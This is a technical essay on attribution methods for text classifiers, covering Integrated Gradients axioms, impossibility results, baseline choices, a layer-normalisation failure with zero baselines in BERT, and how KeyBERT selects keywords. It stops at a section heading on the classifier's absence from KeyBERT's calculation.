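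Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", but the results fit different questions. Raising $x_2$ from 3 to 4 has no effect, which agrees with its score of 0. Setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the score does not mean that $x_2$ is dispensable.

Their other objections to Shapley–Shubik are practical. Eight tokens have 40,320 possible orders, and each order requires one model call per token. The method also runs the model on mixtures of real and baseline inputs, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem with text, since a point halfway between the embeddings of [PAD] and "hate" does not correspond to a word.

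### Repairing the uniqueness proofs

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that Friedman's theorem does not directly carry over to neural networks. The theorem is about cost sharing, where more demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. But a classifier's output can fall as an input grows, and a useful method has to be able to give negative scores.

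Without the two restrictions, some strange methods satisfy the axioms. In the $x_1x_2$ example, a path from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 0) can raise $x_2$ to 1, then raise $x_1$ to 1, then lower $x_2$ back to 0. This path gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of −1. The scores add up to 0, as completeness requires, because the output is 0 at both ends. But $x_2$ gets a negative score even though it has the same value in the input as in the baseline.

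Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn repaired the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. On a monotone path, each coordinate of the input only moves towards its final value. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods, a large family that includes both Integrated Gradients and Shapley–Shubik. For networks with ReLU, the result holds as long as the paths don't run along the kinks.

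The symmetry argument for the straight path also failed. Lerma and Lucas noticed that the axiom restricts the path only when two interchangeable inputs have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the text. In all other cases the path need not be straight, and they gave a formula for one that isn't. They still saw no reason to prefer such a path, since the straight line is the simplest. The axiom almost never applies in a transformer, because it requires two embedding entries that have identical values and that the network treats as interchangeable. Even two occurrences of the same word have different positions.

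*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) closed the gap by adding affine scale invariance. This axiom requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. Such conversions can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input into all ones. All the features then have equal values at both ends of the path, so symmetry applies to every pair and the path has to be the diagonal. Converting back to the original units turns the diagonal into the straight line between the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients is therefore the only method with a single monotone path that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

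Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's other characterisations don't assume a single path. One starts from products such as $x_1^{100}x_2$, with both inputs going from 0 to 2. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the output, because $x_1$ appears in the product 100 times, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Another requires each input's score to be proportional to its size when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. This rule is natural for investors who share a return, but they admit that it looks less natural for a model's inputs. They doubt that a single best attribution method exists and treat the extra axioms as a guide to when Integrated Gradients is suitable. Someone reading a highlighted film review has no obvious reason to require any of these axioms.

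### How little a score reveals about the model

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can infer from the scores alone about how the model would respond to a change. An example with one input, whose baseline is 0 and actual value is 1, shows the core of their answer. Model A outputs $x$. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then declines, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives both a score of 1. Yet a slight increase in the input raises A's output and lowers B's. A third model could match A around $x = 1$ but output −5 at the baseline, and its score would be 6.

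Linearity extends this to many inputs. If a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model, so the same trick works on any input.

In the general theorem, a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows when one input varies within a small range around its real value. The user applies some rule to the scores and answers "yes" or "no". Sensitivity, which here has its statistical meaning and not that of the axioms, is the probability of a correct "yes" that the rule can guarantee for every model in question. Specificity is the same for a correct "no". For any complete and linear method and any rule,

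$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

"No better than random guessing" means no better than a rule that ignores the model, such as tossing a coin, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, or always answering "yes", which has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, not the typical one. A rule guaranteed to answer "yes" in 90% of the cases where "yes" is correct must, for some model in the class, also answer "yes" in at least 90% of the cases where it is wrong.

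The class must be rich enough to include functions that show either behaviour near the input and consist of two linear pieces everywhere else. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The inputs must be continuous, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete inputs with more than a few values. The baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about.

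The theorem covers two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, such as finding out whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. The other is the search for spurious features, such as a watermark that affects a model's reading of an X-ray. A positive score does not imply that increasing the input would increase the output, and a score of 0 does not imply that the model ignores the input. For small enough changes to the input, the plain gradient correctly indicates how the output would change, although it fails sensitivity (a).

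A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered the family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, at an input of 1 and with a suitable baseline. The sign of any complete and linear score differs from the sign of the model's slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and found the right answers by shifting each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

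None of the eight datasets contained text, and the theorem doesn't rule out that training leaves regularities in a classifier that make its scores informative. People reading a highlighted review also tend to ask a different question, which is whether the label would change without a particular word. If "without" means replacing the word with the baseline, the theorem doesn't apply, because the baseline is then part of the range in question. But the axioms don't guarantee that the scores answer this question either. For example, the word "good" in "not good" scores 0, even though deleting it changes the output.

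Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a user can infer little from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as those of Integrated Gradients do. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, misstate this result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Their way out is to state the question precisely and then run the model repeatedly. To find out whether a feature matters, a user can try random values for it and answer "yes" if any output moves by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. This never gives a false "yes". If the feature varies over a range set by $\delta$ and the output changes at a rate of at most $L$, the probability of detecting a real effect with $n$ runs is

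$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels, and about 20,000 runs are enough to detect its effect more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Questions about text can require far fewer runs. To check whether the name "charles" triggers a yes/no answer in the question classifier of Sundararajan and colleagues, one could replace it with a few other names and see whether the prediction changes.

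### Is completeness worth having?

Bilodeau and colleagues partly blame completeness itself, because scores can add up to a meaningful total without each being a good guide to what would happen if an input changed. A similar objection appears in the comments on Apollo Research's LessWrong post *Interpretability*, which defends Integrated Gradients as "a decent attribution method".

In a post, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used Integrated Gradients to measure how strongly features in one layer of a network influence features in the next. Besides the usual axioms, the post requires that if rotating a layer's coordinates places the layer's vector along one of the new axes, that axis should get the whole attribution. The post sketches a proof that only the straight-line path meets this requirement, but the sketch relies on Friedman's theorem without the 2022 correction.

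One commenter accepted the other axioms more readily than completeness, which they did not think a method needed. They also saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, which Integrated Gradients weights as heavily as the derivative at the real input. Someone replied that scores need some fixed total to count as attributions, and asked whether the commenter would also reject Shapley values. Neither was very confident.

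The commenter's position has a drawback. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness is incompatible with a local version of sensitivity, in which an input scores 0 if small changes to it near the text don't change the output. In the saturation example, a local rule gives $x$ a score of 0, while completeness requires a score of 1. A user therefore has to choose between describing the model's behaviour near the text and accounting for the difference in output from the baseline.

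Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness most clearly desirable when the size of the output matters, as when a model sets an insurance premium. Many text classifiers are used only for their top label, but completeness still puts the attribution scores in units of probability. A score of 0.3 does not mean that deleting the word would lower the probability by 0.3. Someone who wants to know whether a word drives the label can therefore use completeness mainly to check the arithmetic.

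Another commenter asked why not just replace a feature with its baseline value and rerun the model. For a single feature, this takes one forward pass, while Integrated Gradients takes dozens of forward and backward passes. But replacing each token in turn takes 8 runs for an 8-token review and 400 for a 400-token one, whereas 50 steps of Integrated Gradients score all the tokens in either text.

### What the axioms leave open

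One score per token cannot show whether words act together or separately. For a two-word text, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is deleted. The model $x_1x_2$ outputs 1 only when both words are present, while in $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ each word adds ½ by itself. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each word ½ in both models. But deleting one word lowers the output from 1 to 0 in the first model and from 1 to ½ in the second.

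The theorems also cover only the raw scores, which people rarely see. Subtracting the text's mean score, as Potts does, gives a non-zero score to tokens that the model ignores, which violates sensitivity (b). Summing absolute values, as Fan and colleagues did for kidney tumours, violates completeness. The colours that a tool displays may therefore not satisfy the axioms, even if it computes Integrated Gradients correctly.

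The axioms don't cover how people interpret attributions. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is what would happen if someone changed a feature, and they call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. For example, a moderator who sees "idiot" highlighted will probably conclude that the post would have passed without that word. Whether that is true depends on the classifier, and only an experiment can settle it.

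The axioms also hold for every baseline, whether it is a row of [PAD] tokens, a vector of zeros or a different review. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows that a baseline is necessary, using a model whose output is constant. If the output is always 0.7, sensitivity (b) gives every input a score of 0, so the scores can't add up to the output. They can only add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, which is 0. But the axioms don't determine which baseline to use, and Apollo Research admitted it had no principled way to choose one.

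## What the baseline stands for and how it changes the scores

When people blame something for an outcome, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Sundararajan and colleagues base Integrated Gradients on this comparison, using the baseline to represent the absence of the input's features. A token's score is its share of the difference between the classifier's output for the text and its output for the baseline. Different baselines can therefore give different scores for the same text and classifier, and each set of scores can be correct for its own baseline.

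### "Not good" from other starting points

With the empty text (0, 0) as the baseline, the model $F(n, g) = g - 2ng$ gave −1 to "not" and 0 to "good". Now suppose the baseline is (1, 0), a text in which "not" is already present. Along the path, $n$ stays at 1 while $g$ rises from 0 to 1, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_{\text{not}} = (1 - 1)\int_0^1 -2\alpha\,d\alpha = 0, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_{\text{good}} = \int_0^1 (1 - 2)\,d\alpha = -1.$$

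The ranking reverses, although the model and the text are the same as before. Neither result is a mistake. Adding "good" to a text that already contains "not" really does lower the score from 0 to −1, and this baseline asks about nothing else. Two more baselines give two more answers:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of "not" | Score of "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the empty text | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
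| (1, 0), "not" | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 1), "good" | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| (½, ½), half of each word | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −1 |

The model outputs 0 at three of these baselines, so their scores add up to the same total, but each baseline divides that total differently. A user therefore can't choose among the three by looking at the output at the baseline.

### What counts as a missing word

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes the baseline as a model of missingness. In game theory, where the method's mathematics comes from, a player can simply be left out of the game. A neural network needs a value for every input, and any value used to represent a missing input may itself carry information.

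Their example is a medical model with blood sugar among its inputs. A baseline of 0 is supposed to mean "no information", but a blood sugar of 0 would be fatal. If a patient did have that reading, Integrated Gradients would give it a score of 0, because it doesn't differ from the baseline. Likewise, when the baseline is a black image, the black parts of a killer whale get a score of 0, even if the classifier recognised the whale by them.

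This blindness also occurs in text. Most recipes hold the [CLS] and [SEP] tokens fixed, so those tokens score 0. Real words also score 0 if the tokenizer replaced them with [UNK] and the baseline consists of unknown tokens.

Image studies show that the choice of baseline can matter a great deal, though not in a consistent direction. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested ordinary Integrated Gradients on 500 images, and its score rose from 0.156 with an all-zero image to 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve baselines and found that their effects depended on the model. On one measure, random noise did better than the zero image with one network (0.618 against 0.591) and worse with another (0.455 against 0.489).

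### The candidates for text

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector for text. Training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, they argue, so an embedding of length zero is the limit of unimportance. They admit that it is not a valid input, whereas a black image is. The argument also looks weaker for BERT than for their text models, which were not transformers. Layer normalisation stretches every token's vector to a standard spread before the first attention layer, so a short vector arrives there as long as any other. (This objection is an inference from BERT's design.)

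Two studies of language models reported problems with a zero baseline. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in the scores for a question-answering example and suggested that a zero baseline may not suit word embeddings. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) examined the path from a zero baseline to the input in large language models. About halfway along, words irrelevant to the prediction, such as "and", often had the highest scores. It concluded that Integrated Gradients performs poorly when the intermediate inputs are unlike the training data.

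[PAD] is a real token, and the argument for using it as a baseline is that it carries no content. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) argues that models learn to treat it as uninformative because padding occurs regardless of the text or label. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that [PAD] is untrained, so its embedding could lie close to some words and far from others. BERT's attention mask supports this objection, because it hides padding during training and so gives the model little opportunity to learn how to process the unmasked [PAD] tokens in a typical baseline. The argument for [PAD] is stronger for a model without this mask, such as a convolutional classifier that processes padding like any other token.

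The preferred baseline in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* is [MASK], which replaced all sorts of words during pretraining and should therefore be about equally close to all of them. How well this works depends on how the model was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses [MASK] as the baseline for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position. Such a model learns to use [MASK] as a sign for "no information at this position", and its training includes texts with many masks. BERT's training never masked most of a text, so for a fine-tuned classifier, a review made up entirely of [MASK] is about as unlike the training data as one made up of [PAD].

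There is also some reason to treat the unknown token, [UNK], as a blank. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists it among the possible baselines, and *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) uses a row of unknown tokens as an "empty sentence" from which its tests start. But [UNK] stands for a word that is present. It also appears rarely in BERT's input, and in unusual contexts, such as alongside foreign scripts and odd symbols.

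The average embedding favours no single word, but it corresponds to no token, and averaging over the whole vocabulary gives an obscure word piece as much weight as "the". In the table above, (½, ½) represents the average embedding. As a baseline, it gives both words a negative score, which neither the empty text nor the text "not" does.

A neutral text is the only candidate baseline that could have appeared in the classifier's training data. If "the film was long" is the baseline for "the film was good", only the last word differs, so "good" receives the whole difference between the classifier's outputs, and its score measures the effect of having "good" instead of "long". Neutral texts are awkward baselines for longer inputs, because the baseline needs as many tokens as the real text and the method compares each token with whichever one is at the same position. A supposedly neutral text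 may also have content that affects the classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal, so that the scores reflect only the input.

With any of these candidate baselines, even a neutral text, the points between the baseline and the real text are unrealistic. Sturmfels and colleagues point out the same problem for images.

### What the classifier should output at the baseline

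Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself and a reader can ignore the baseline when interpreting them. They warn that a near-zero output isn't enough to make a baseline good. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring the model's output for "elephant" to zero, but the changed picture would be a poor baseline because the scores would partly reflect that change.

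For a classifier with two labels, "near zero" is ambiguous. If the baseline's probability of being "negative" is near 0, its probability of being "positive" is near 1. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, instead want a prediction that represents uncertainty, which here would be 0.5. Both conditions hold if $F$ is the difference between the two logits, since a difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. But 0.5 isn't obviously right for every classifier. Only 9.7% of the comments in Liu and Avci's training data were toxic, so a classifier with no information about a comment should arguably give a probability of about 0.1 for "toxic".

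Measurements show that a supposedly blank text can have a clear lean. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, report the output for texts made only of [MASK] or only of [PAD]:

| Tokens in the text | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Output for [PAD] | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

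The values exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities. If a 100-token text has an output of 3, its scores from the [PAD] baseline add up to only 1.88. The remaining 1.12 is the model's output for the blank text and isn't attributed to any word. For very short texts, neither token is neutral. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that training may have altered the embedding of [PAD], whereas *Sequential Integrated Gradients* objects that the embedding is untrained. Either could be true, depending on how the model was trained.

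In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison that included the zero vector. Their model, BERTAgent, is a version of RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. Its output was closest to 0 with the zero vector at most text lengths, but between 10 and 20 tokens it was closest with [PAD] and the average embedding. In long texts, the output for those two baselines drifted away from 0, especially for the average embedding. The output for [MASK] was steady but always further from 0 than the output for the zero vector. The zero vector was also among the best baselines in tests that remove high-scoring words, where [MASK] did worst.

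[PAD] looks doubtful for long texts in both studies, but they don't agree on a replacement. A user can test each candidate baseline on a particular classifier with one forward pass, using an input as long as the text to be explained. How a model combines its tokens also matters. In *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026), one classifier averaged all the token vectors before choosing a label, and setting every embedding to zero didn't make its output uniform across the labels.

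### Why a zero vector can fail in BERT

In BERT's embedding block, layer normalisation acts on the sum of a token's three embeddings. If $x$ is the summed vector and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its 768 numbers, the result is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta.$$

Training sets the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$, $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies both $x - \mu$ and $\sigma$ by $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ cancels as long as $\varepsilon$ is negligible. For example, the vectors (4, 2, 0) and (0.04, 0.02, 0) both become (1.22, 0, −1.22) before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied. *Layer Normalization* (2016) notes that rescaling a single input therefore doesn't change a model's prediction.

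If the baseline sets the whole sum to zero, the points on the path are $\alpha x$, which is the real text with every vector shortened by the same factor. The normalisation undoes the shortening, and the layers above receive the same numbers at $\alpha = 0.02$ as at $\alpha = 1$. The output is then constant along almost the whole path, $F(\alpha x) = F(x)$, and differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives

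$$\nabla F(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla F(x).$$

As the vectors shrink, the gradient grows but keeps its direction. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the same inverse relation for layer normalisation, and *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) for normalised vectors in general.

These growing gradients don't produce large token scores. Layer normalisation treats each token separately, so lengthening the vector $x_t$ of a single token also leaves the output unchanged. The output therefore has a slope of 0 in the direction of $x_t$:

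$$x_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t} F(\alpha x) = 0.$$

Integrated Gradients averages the left side along the path to get the signed score of token $t$. Every point contributes 0, except those so close to the baseline that $\varepsilon$ is no longer negligible.

Ali and colleagues proved the corresponding result for gradient times input, where only a fraction $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \sigma^2)$ of the total score remains after the scores are traced back through layer normalisation. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) extended the result to Integrated Gradients, showing that with a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps, the computed sum through layer normalisation approaches 0 as $\varepsilon$ does. Its remedy is to treat the denominator as a constant when computing gradients, which the paper tested on image models.

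The computed score vanishes, but completeness still requires the exact scores to add up to $F(x) - F(0)$. The output changes by this full amount in a very short part of the path next to zero, where $\alpha\sigma$ is not much larger than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. *Power law graph attention* (2026) bounds how far layer normalisation departs from exact scale invariance, and the bound grows as $1/\alpha^2$ as the vector shrinks.

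BERT's standard value for $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-12}$. If a token's summed embedding has a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the sliver near the baseline ends at about $\alpha = 0.00002$. With 50 evenly spaced steps, the point nearest the baseline is at 0.02, a thousand times further out, where the surviving fraction is about one in a million. Gauss–Legendre quadrature with 50 points starts at about 0.0006, still almost 30 times as far out as the end of the sliver.

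These formulas imply that the convergence gap will be nearly as large as the total the scores should explain, and that going from 50 steps to 300 will hardly reduce it, so anyone who checks the gap will notice the problem. They also imply that the exact scores would be reasonable if software could compute them. Inside the sliver, the normalised vectors grow from zero to full size along a nearly straight line, so the exact scores are close to those from interpolating after the normalisation.

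Unsigned scores hide the failure. The 768 attributions of a token add up to 0, but they are not 0 individually. With $m$ evenly spaced steps, each equals its gradient times input multiplied by

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m},$$

which is about 4.5 for 50 steps and 6.3 for 300. Someone who takes absolute sums or vector lengths gets a plausible set of highlights, but the ranking is that of gradient times input, at 50 times the cost. *DBR* (2025) combines a zero baseline with vector lengths in order to find shortcut words. Its rankings would have this flaw if it scaled the summed embedding, though not if it scaled only the word embeddings.

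That exception matters because many programs scale only the word embeddings. If $w$ is the word's embedding and $p$ is the sum of the other two embeddings, the vector on the path is $\alpha w + p$. Its direction changes as $\alpha$ grows, and normalisation can't undo that. The change may still be uneven. If $w$ and $p$ are at right angles and $w$ is three times as long, the vector makes half its turn in the first quarter of the path.

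The problem also doesn't arise when the interpolation happens after the normalisation, as in the recipes of Captum's BERT tutorial, Seldon and Potts. A baseline of [PAD] or [MASK] avoids it too, because the vector's direction then changes along the path. Many text-generating models have no normalisation directly after the embeddings and pass the unnormalised vectors through residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) shows that these connections and the bias terms break scale invariance. Residual connections don't prevent the problem in BERT, because its first normalisation comes before any of them.

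Aghababaei and colleagues evidently avoided the problem, since their convergence gaps with a zero baseline were only slightly larger than with [MASK], which had the smallest gaps. This is probably because they interpolated word embeddings and left the position embeddings unchanged, although RoBERTa's larger $\varepsilon$ may have helped.

*Beyond Attention* (Nelson, 2026) describes a close parallel outside language, a transformer that detects bowel disease from gut bacteria. Each token is the sum of a species embedding and an abundance embedding. Nelson's baseline keeps the species embedding and replaces only the abundance embedding with the one learned for zero abundance. In preliminary runs, this gave much smaller convergence gaps than an all-zero token. Nelson doesn't analyse the cause, so scale invariance is only one possible explanation. The species embeddings all score 0 with this baseline,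 but Nelson stresses that this doesn't mean the model ignores them. The same caution applies to position embeddings when a baseline keeps them fixed.

### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is convincing, one can use many and average the scores. Erion and colleagues, in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), call this expected gradients. They draw the baselines from a distribution $D$, usually the training data, and define the score of input $i$ as

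$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

In practice, a program repeatedly picks a random training example as the baseline and a random point on the path from that baseline to the real input, computes the gradient there, and averages the results. The scores add up to the model's output for the real input minus its average output over the baselines. A "missing" feature is then one whose value is unknown and could be any typical value.

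Suppose the training data for the "not good" model consist of the texts "", "not", "good" and "not good" in equal numbers. Averaging the scores from these four baselines gives "not" a score of −0.75 and "good" a score of −0.25. If the data contain only "" and "good", the scores are −1.5 and 0. Expected gradients therefore replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution, as Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge.

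Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any token that matches the baseline. Averaging over many baselines reduces this problem, because a token rarely matches many of them at once, but it converges more slowly. In the image experiments of Sturmfels and colleagues, expected gradients were further from completeness than ordinary Integrated Gradients with the same number of samples.

They also compared baselines by removing the top-scored pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how much the output fell. Samples from the training data and uniform noise did better than most alternatives. A blurred baseline did just as well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a test can favour a baseline that represents missing pixels the same way the test does. They concluded that no baseline was best. All their experiments used images.

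Aghababaei and colleagues tested averaging over baselines on text, using GradientSHAP, Captum's version of expected gradients. It was among the worst of their methods. This is weak evidence against expected gradients, because GradientSHAP probably computed far too few gradients to give stable scores. They ran it with its standard settings, and it took 0.05 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for Integrated Gradients with 300 steps. Training texts are also harder to use as baselines than images of equal size. They differ in length, so a program has to cut or pad them, and the tenth token of one review has no particular relation to the tenth token of another.

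### Starting from an undecided prediction

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, avoid choosing a baseline input. They specify that the model should give every label the same probability when it has no evidence, and their method finds a path to that output.

The path starts at the real input. FRInGe takes the square roots of the predicted probabilities, which turns every possible prediction into a point on a sphere, and draws the shortest arc from the input's prediction to the uniform one. For "I hate this so much!", the probabilities start at 0.9995 and 0.0005 and are about 0.85 and 0.15 halfway along the arc. FRInGe then changes the input in small steps so that the model's predictions roughly follow the arc, and adds up the gradients along the way. The scores are complete relative to the input where the path ends, whose prediction may not be exactly uniform.

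By construction, this meets Liu and Avci's requirement that the prediction be uncertain. The final input may still contain information, since a classifier can be undecided about an input that resembles the original. Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar worry about the altered microscope, though FRInGe limits the size of its steps and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe on six image classifiers, but not on text. It clearly improved one measure of attribution quality and was competitive on others. For a text classifier, the path would end at embeddings that match no words, so a user couldn't read the baseline and judge whether it was blank. The penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels would also need a replacement, because neighbouring words often have unrelated embeddings.

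Martino and Tschiatschek mention that the target could favour a chosen alternative label or represent a tie between two labels, instead of being uniform. With a topic classifier, a user could then ask specifically why an article was labelled "business" and not "politics".

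## How KeyBERT picks keywords, and what it leaves out

Grootendorst released KeyBERT in 2020 and describes it in *Keyword Extraction with BERT* as a minimal, easy-to-use way to find the words and phrases that best represent a document. It requires only a text and a model that turns text into vectors, whereas Integrated Gradients requires a classifier, a label to explain and a baseline. People now also use KeyBERT to highlight the words behind a classifier's label, but that requires information about the label, which KeyBERT's calculation doesn't use.

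### From a text to five keywords

KeyBERT first lists candidate keywords. It uses the count vectoriser from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, to convert the text to lower case, remove common "stop words" such as "the", and list each remaining word once. The user can also ask for phrases of two or more words.

An embedding model then turns the whole text into one vector, $e(d)$, and each candidate into another, $e(c)$. A candidate's score is the cosine similarity of the two:

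$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{e(c)\cdot e(d)}{\lVert e(c)\rVert\,\lVert e(d)\rVert}.$$

By default, KeyBERT returns the five candidates with the highest scores. For the paragraph on supervised learning in KeyBERT's documentation, the best single word, "learning", scored 0.46. Allowing phrases of up to two words gives a new top five with higher scores:

| One or two words | Score |
|---|---|
| learning algorithm | 0.70 |
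| machine learning | 0.63 |
| supervised learning | 0.60 |
| algorithm analyzes | 0.59 |
| learning function | 0.59 |

Single words were also candidates in this run, but none made the top five, presumably because a pair of words captures more of the paragraph's meaning. "Algorithm analyzes" is a subject and its verb, not a term, and comes from the sentence "A supervised learning algorithm analyzes the training data".

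Some candidates don't occur in the text. The vectoriser deletes some words before it forms phrases, so "learning a function" becomes "learning function". One phrase in the documentation, "new examples optimal", joins the end of one sentence to the start of the next.

The deleted words can also matter to a classifier. Scikit-learn's English stop words include "not", "no" and "never", so with default settings the only candidate in "not good" is "good". In "I hate this so much!", the only candidate is "hate", so KeyBERT would return it. A sentiment classifier probably relies on that word most, but KeyBERT would also return it for a classifier that sorts texts by language or length.

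The embedding model processes each candidate as a separate text, so "cold" gets the same vector in a weather report as in a review of an actor's performance. Only the document's vector reflects the context in which a term appears, although Khan et al. (2022), in *Impact analysis of keyword extraction using contextual word embedding*, credit KeyBERT with capturing that context.

### Avoiding near-duplicates

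The candidates closest to a text are often also close to each other, so the top five can be five versions of one phrase. KeyBERT offers two ways to reduce this repetition.

Max Sum starts with a pool of the candidates most similar to the document, 20 by default, and picks the five that are least similar to each other. It compares all 15,504 possible sets of five. A larger pool gives more varied keywords but lets in candidates that represent the text poorly. Grootendorst advises keeping the pool below 20% of the number of different words in the text, so a pool of 20 suits a text with more than 100 different words.

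Maximal Marginal Relevance, or MMR, picks keywords one at a time. The first is the candidate most similar to the document. Each later pick is the candidate with the highest value of

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathrm{sim}(c, d) \;-\; \delta\,\max_{k \in K}\,\mathrm{sim}(c, k),$$

where $K$ is the set of keywords already picked and $\delta$ is a diversity setting between 0 and 1. The first term rewards similarity to the document, and the second penalises similarity to the closest keyword already on the list.

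Suppose three candidates have document similarities of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.45. The first two have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the first and third have a similarity of 0.2. MMR picks the first candidate, and with $\delta = 0.5$ the other two get

$$\text{second: } 0.5 \times 0.58 - 0.5 \times 0.9 = -0.16, \qquad \text{third: } 0.5 \times 0.45 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.125.$$

The third candidate therefore comes next, although it is the least similar to the document. In this example, it ranks above the second candidate when $\delta$ exceeds about 0.16.

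The documentation shows the effect on three-word phrases from the supervised-learning paragraph, with their similarities to the document:

| Diversity 0.2 | Similarity | Diversity 0.7 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| algorithm generalize training | 0.77 | algorithm generalize training | 0.77 |
| learning algorithm analyzes | 0.76 | supervised learning algorithm | 0.75 |
| learning machine learning | 0.76 | determine class labels | 0.48 |
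| supervised learning algorithm | 0.75 | new examples optimal | 0.42 |
| learning algorithm generalize | 0.75 | labels unseen instances | 0.16 |

The higher setting covers more of the paragraph, but "labels unseen instances" has little similarity to it.

Removing near-duplicates is useful in a summary but makes less sense in an explanation of a label. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", a sentiment classifier may rely on both words, but MMR is likely to drop one because it resembles the other.

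KeyBERT took MMR and much else from EmbedRank, which Bennani-Smires, Musat and colleagues had introduced two years earlier in *Simple Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction using Sentence Embeddings* (2018). *NLP-Powered Repository and Search Engine for Academic Papers* (2024), which applies KeyBERT to research on cyber risk, credits the MMR formula to earlier work by Carbonell and Goldstein (1998).

EmbedRank also ranks candidates by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the document's, but its candidates are noun phrases with zero or more adjectives followed by one or more nouns. It rescales the two kinds of similarity before combining them, so that a setting of 0.5 gives relevance and diversity equal importance. KeyBERT uses the raw similarities, so 0.5 doesn't guarantee an equal balance.

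### The classifier is missing from the calculation

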